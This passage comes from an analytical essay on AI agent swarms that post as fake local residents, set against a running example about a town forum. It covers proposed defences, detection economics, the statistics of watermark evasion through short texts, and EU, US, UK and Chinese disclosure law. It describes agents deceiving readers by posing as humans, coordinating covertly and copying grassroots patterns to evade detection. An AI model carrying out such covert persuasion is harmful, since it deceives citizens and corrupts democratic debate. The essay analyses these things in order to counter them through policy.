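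Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. If the forum accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, the car-park employee could open three accounts. Opening forty would require credentials from at least fourteen people. Phone verification for forty accounts costs about $4 at British prices. The forum could also stop a banned user from signing up again with the same credential, because it would produce the same code.

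This would exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers needn't rely on government papers, and that services can stay open to people without credentials and require them only for extra features. They add that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity. But they concede that readers may discount posts from unverified people. If the forum ranked verified residents first, an unverified resident could still post about the closure, but fewer people would see the post.

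People could also rent out their identities. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if one credential can open unlimited accounts. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential, so that each rental provides only a few, but accept that someone may still hand a single verified account to an AI. How well the limit works depends on the rental price, which nobody knows yet. The price could be low, because people who never use the town forum lose little by renting out their place on it. They needn't live in the town either, because the basic credential doesn't show where its holder lives. The forum could ask for separate proof of residence, but then members would have to disclose more about themselves.

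The objection about anonymity is harder to answer with cryptography alone. The design prevents the issuer and the forum from linking a resident's posts to a name through the credential, even if they cooperate. But websites can track people in other ways, and a dishonest service could trick users into uploading their identity papers by claiming that their credentials need renewing. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. People who fear exposure may stay silent even if the system works as promised. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open software and a choice of issuers, but these would help only where people are free to choose.

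The choice of issuer matters for Reddit too. It is considering several options, including World ID, which scans people's faces and irises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World ID. Some governments have restricted the project's data collection, though they later lifted some restrictions.

### Making a swarm expensive

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop swarms completely. They want to make attacks more complicated and costly, and to make discovery more likely. A simple calculation shows how their proposals could work together. If an operator needs *N* accounts, each costs *a* to open and build up, and the platform removes a share *q* of them every month, then replacing the lost accounts costs

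*N* × *a* × *q*

a month. The figures below are invented.

| Defences | Cost per account | Removed each month | Monthly cost of keeping 40 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $5 | 5% | $10 |
| Better detection | $5 | 50% | $100 |
| Accounts harder to get | $50 | 5% | $100 |
| Both | $50 | 50% | $1,000 |

Defences of this kind work better against mass campaigns than against a determined local one. The owner of the car park might still pay $1,000 a month to keep Mill Street open, but an operator who wanted forty accounts on each of a thousand forums would have to pay $1 million a month.

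Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search live traffic continuously for unusual coordination, regardless of the posts' content, so that they can remove more accounts. They expect operators to respond by copying the patterns of real grassroots movements. Stricter detection would then also remove more real residents, and appealing takes time for an ordinary person but not for a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. This would help people who are wrongly flagged, but it might also show operators which accounts to replace.

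Public audits would let outsiders check the platforms' work. Audits wouldn't directly affect the people who run fake accounts, but they could push platforms to remove more of those accounts. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary promises are enough, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't recognise the fakes. They suggest excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

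Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let readers hide them or move them down the feed. The scoring could run on the reader's device to protect privacy. Labels would make each fake account less useful to its operator without removing it, and a mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken ban. But the shields would have little effect on operators if few readers turned them on. Schroeder and colleagues also want to pool readers' feedback as an early warning, and admit that a swarm could exploit this by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents.

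Platforms could make accounts harder to get by requiring stronger proof of identity, rechecking it periodically or charging a symbolic fee. A one-dollar fee would cost the car-park employee $40 and each real resident $1. The $40 is only a small deterrent, and Adler and colleagues note that fees are hardest on people with low incomes. Schroeder and colleagues also favour letting verified people post anonymously, as personhood credentials would.

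An operator can reuse the same methods on several platforms as long as investigators don't share their findings. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. Platforms and outside researchers could then get the kind of help that OpenAI gave Anthropic in Kenya. When more organisations can recognise an operation's habits, its operator has to rebuild more of its methods after being caught.

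Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of their proposal for defensive AI agents, which would detect influence campaigns and post clearly labelled replies. They would allow such agents only under independent oversight, because a government could use them to drown out its critics.

Other measures aim to make influence operations less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. This would hurt channels that depend on advertising, but a government that pays for propaganda doesn't need the revenue. Schroeder and colleagues also want to disrupt the market where private firms sell fake engagement and whole campaigns, and they want the safeguards to cover political parties, officeholders and their contractors. They acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific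 sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns.

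## What the law requires

Many of these measures would need legislation, and several governments already have laws relevant to fake crowds. Suppose a contractor abroad fine-tunes an open-weight model on the town forum's old posts and uses it to write short comments about Mill Street, posted in the names of invented local parents who worry that diverted traffic will pass the school. The contractor's legal position depends on which country the town is in, who is paying, and sometimes whether a person or a program posts the comments.

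### Labels in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes three relevant duties. Providers, the Act's term for companies that make AI systems, must design systems that converse with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also mark the text, images, sound and video their systems generate so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI, must visibly label AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest.

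Lawmakers changed one date just before the deadline, giving systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The amending law has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The extension has now ended, so all three duties apply in full. The best guide to what they mean is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute.

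The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, so a campaign that complied could not stay covert. The same duty applies to a provider outside the EU if the intended audience is in the EU. The contractor is probably a provider too, because anyone who modifies an existing system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of a new one. A lawyer might object that a covert contractor does not put the system into service under its own name.

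This first duty covers only direct contact between a machine and a person. If an employee reads each comment and posts it by hand, residents are legally dealing with the employee. The Commission expects someone to review the text properly and send it, so having a person who could step in but never does is not enough. A contractor who skips this review to save money is therefore subject to the duty.

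The second duty, marking, doesn't apply to the company that released the open-weight model if it released only the model. The Commission treats a model on its own as a component and only encourages its maker to build in marks. The duty applies to the contractor, who turns the model into a working system.

Even if the contractor obeyed the law, its posts might carry no watermark. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out voluntary measures that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code exempts "very short text" from watermarking, which Freshfields interprets as anything under 200 tokens (*EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). A token is a word or part of a word, so 200 tokens make about 150 English words, more than most parents would write in a complaint about traffic.

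There is a statistical reason for the exemption. Suppose a watermark secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and nudges the model towards one of them, so that 65% of its tokens come from that half instead of the usual 50%. In a text of *n* tokens, the machine exceeds the human average by 0.15*n* tokens, while human texts vary by chance with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

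0.15*n* / (√*n*/2) = 0.3√*n*

For a 40-token comment, the ratio is 1.9, and about 4% of human comments would look just as suspicious. For 200 tokens, it is 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach. Analysing forty short comments together would give a very clear result, but an investigator would first have to suspect that they belonged together.

The third duty is to add a visible label. The Commission treats sharing opinions, not just facts, as informing the public, and it treats local affairs as matters of public interest. One of its examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. A comment about traffic outside the school would therefore probably need a label if the forum is open to everyone. A comment that said only "Vote no on Thursday" might not need one if a regulator thought it too short to inform anybody.

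A publisher can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include checking facts, and the Commission wants the responsible person or organisation to publish contact details. Newspapers can do this easily, but the contractor would have to name someone who takes responsibility for what the forty invented parents post.

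A resident who asks a chatbot to write an angry comment doesn't have to label it, because the Act doesn't cover purely personal uses of AI. The owner of the car park probably doesn't have to label anything either. According to the Commission, a company that orders an advertisement from an agency isn't a deployer unless it controls whether and how the agency uses AI. The owner could therefore buy the whole campaign and leave the duty to label it with the contractor.

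National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office handles only systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The contractor's system is neither, so the case would go to a national authority. That authority would have to identify a company that hides its identity, and then collect a fine from it even though it may own nothing in the EU.

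### Rules for platforms and paid politics

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures against them. Platforms must consider inauthentic use and automated manipulation of their services, so a crowd of fake commenters can fall under these duties even if every comment is lawful. The legal scholar Enarsson argues that the EU avoids censoring content by regulating in this way. The Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

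None of this applies to the town's own forum, which is far too small. If the argument took place in a Facebook group, Meta would have the duty, but forty comments in one town are hardly a systemic risk, though a thousand such campaigns might be. CETEP's policy brief *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) proposes counting the damage that synthetic content does to the information environment as a systemic risk in itself, which would make that easier to argue. But in January, the Global Disinformation Index (2026) warned that Washington might press EU members to dilute the Act before its review in 2027.

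The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence a vote or a regulatory decision, including a local one, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Each message must carry a label and name its sponsor. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU generally can't buy such advertising. Covert comments seem to fit the definition, although legislators mostly had ordinary advertisements in mind. The car park's owner would also find this regulation harder to escape, because a sponsor has to declare that the service it is buying is political.

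Mako (2026), in *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, thinks the AI Act and the Digital Services Act suit an earlier stage of the problem, because they deal mainly with platforms' compliance and single pieces of content and do not address coordination between AI agents. A quarter of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 used AI tools, and Mako expects agents to make such operations more autonomous. Mako wants a permanent team at the European Centre for Democratic Resilience to test defences by imitating these operations, and public funding for tools that detect coordinated agents.

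Mako also complained that official guidance treated agents as just another interface for existing tools. The Commission's guidelines, published twelve days later, require agents to disclose that they are AI, even when several work together. But each agent has this duty separately, towards the people it talks to. No rule in the AI Act addresses agents that agree beforehand on what to say. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, found a similar gap in an EU code of practice for model developers. The code recognises that agents can create risks together even when no single output is harmful, but gives no guidance on how to deal with them.

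Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover AI agents' likes and reposts either. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU*, by the research organisation GovAI, had argued that the article probably requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, because people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion. The Commission decided that such actions aren't synthetic content and need no mark. Mako's criticism is therefore right about the AI Act but too harsh on the Digital Services Act, which covers coordination, at least on the largest platforms.

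### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes a patchwork of state bot laws, narrow election rules and occasional prosecutions.

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, is the best known of the state laws. It forbids knowingly using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Prosecutors must therefore prove both the deception and its purpose. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Under this test, a bot's comment meant to sway a city council would be lawful, while one meant to sway voters in an election might not be.

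The law has other gaps. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, produced without a person, so an employee who pastes in the comments may again fall outside it. It applies only to sites with at least ten million American visitors a month, and it doesn't require those sites to look for bots. California's attorney general can enforce it through the state's unfair-competition law, but there have been no well-known cases.

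The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign client to register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. The Act could apply if a foreign government hired the contractor, but would not if the car park's American owner did, even though residents would read the same comments. Prosecutors used the failure to register as part of their 2018 case against the Internet Research Agency. They have also brought cases against foreign bot operations under sanctions and money-laundering laws, according to The Regulatory Review.

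In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The same memo disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed the office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, and in August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials accused several of these units of policing Americans' speech. The statutes stayed in force, but the government had fewer people assigned to find contractors like this one.

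Any broader law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the leading case, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio in 1988, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving her name off. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature was unconstitutional, but it left room for narrower laws against fraud. A law against inventing parents would therefore have to let real parents like McIntyre remain anonymous. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so a rule aimed at them would be easier to defend. But the Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political material, so a rule that kept it from them could still be challenged.

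Federal policy in 2026 has moved away from creating new legal duties. The Regulatory Review reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws, including bot-disclosure laws. In March, the White House advised against creating any new federal body to regulate AI. Senator Adam Schiff has reintroduced a bill on political deepfakes, but fake images are a different problem from text comments posted by fake people.

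### Britain and China

Britain's foreign-interference offence fits the contractor's conduct better than any of the disclosure laws. Under the National Security Act 2023, it is a crime to make a misrepresentation for a foreign power, intending to interfere in British political life. Lying about one's identity counts as misrepresentation, and presenting true information in a misleading way can count too. The accuracy of the remark about the bus route would be no defence. The offence covers conduct abroad and carries up to 14 years in prison.

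Prosecutors would still have to show that the contractor was acting for a foreign power or meant to benefit one, and that it knew or should have known this. The offence wouldn't cover a campaign run for the car park's owner. Prosecutors would also have to find the contractor, which is harder than finding a platform. For that reason, the offence may have more practical effect through the Online Safety Act, which lists it among the crimes that platforms must take steps against. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine platforms that fail to do so.

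China's labelling rules have been in force since September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to text that could confuse the public and hidden labels to the files they produce. People who post AI content must declare it. In case they don't, platforms must check for hidden labels, and if they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. This puts some of the burden on platforms, which the state can regulate. It also relies on detectors, which produce false alarms, and gives officials more control over what people post. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so they probably wouldn't stop a Chinese contractor from using its own model on a foreign forum.

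| Rule | Who has the duty | Does it reach the contractor's comments? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI must disclose itself in conversation | The system's maker, here probably the contractor | Yes, if the program replies by itself | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU: machine-readable marks | The system's maker | Yes, but the code exempts very short text from watermarking | The same authorities |
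| EU: visible label on public-interest text | The organisation using the AI | Probably | The same authorities |
| EU: systemic-risk duty | Very large platforms | Only as part of a much wider problem | European Commission |
| EU: political advertising | The sponsor and the firms it pays | Probably, if the aim is to influence a vote or decision | National authorities |
| California: bot disclosure | Whoever uses the bot | Only if automated, on a large site, and meant to sway an election | State attorney general |
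| US: foreign-agent registration | Anyone doing political work there for a foreign client | Only if the client is foreign | Justice Department |
| UK: foreign interference | Anyone acting for a foreign power | Only if a foreign power is involved | Police and prosecutors, with Ofcom overseeing platforms |
| China: AI labels | AI services, users and platforms in China | Probably not, if aimed abroad | Cyberspace Administration of China |

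### Whether disclosure catches anyone dishonest

By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's marking code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Organisations like these have reputations and known addresses, so they will label their text, but a company that makes its living from deception is more likely to pose as forty parents and has every reason not to label what it writes.

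Relying on watermarks could lead moderators to suspect innocent people as well as miss the guilty. If a resident has a commercial chatbot correct the grammar of a 300-word complaint, the text needs no watermark, but the Commission wants one if the chatbot changes the style, structure and meaning. The contractor's comments would carry no watermark because they are short and come from a private model. A moderator who trusted watermarks would therefore suspect a resident who used the chatbot to rewrite a complaint, and clear the contractor. GovAI adds that labels may fail because people ignore them, or because most online content eventually carries one.

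Supporters of disclosure can reply that authorities can prove a breach of the duty. To act against the contractor for failing to label its text, a regulator needn't show that the traffic claim is false, that anyone believed it, or that it changed the vote. A platform that bans undisclosed bots can likewise remove the accounts without proving any of this. Marking the text that commercial chatbots produce could help too, since many of the operators caught so far used ChatGPT or Claude. To avoid detection, those operators would have to keep their texts short, remove the marks or run their own models, and each of these options has drawbacks.

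The law is most effective against offenders that the authorities can reach. It doesn't require labels on articles published before August 2026. But a French agency that ran fake news sites today, as LKM did, would have to either label its AI-written articles or review them properly and name someone responsible for them. If it did neither, a French authority could fine it. When the contractor is abroad, the same duty mostly helps platforms and investigators justify acting against its accounts.

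Even full compliance with Article 50 would tell residents only that the comments were written with AI, not that one client had paid for all forty. If the contractor hired people to write the comments by hand, Article 50 wouldn't apply at all. The rules on political advertising and foreign agents address the deception more directly, because they require someone to disclose who is paying.

### Operations by democracies

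Some analysts want democracies to use these methods themselves. Yayboke, chief operating officer of the AI company FilterLabs.AI, argues in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the United States is neglecting offence. AI agents could map which sites and voices matter in a closed country such as Russia or Iran, follow what people there discuss, suggest whom to address and when, and write the messages. Yayboke thinks timing and targeting matter as much as content.

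Under Yayboke's conditions, the United States would never use such tools on its own population or produce content that encourages harm to civilians, and people would control the process at several points. But Yayboke argues that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets that show no restraint.

A past campaign gives some reason to doubt that such limits would hold. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic. That campaign put civilians' health at risk even though people had to approve it. Material planted abroad can also reach Americans, who read foreign sites and use chatbots trained on them.

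The EU's AI Act would do little to stop European governments from running these operations, because it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, an intelligence service could run forty accounts posing as parents on a foreign forum without labelling any of them as AI. Its government would then find it harder to object if another country did the same on a forum in its own country.
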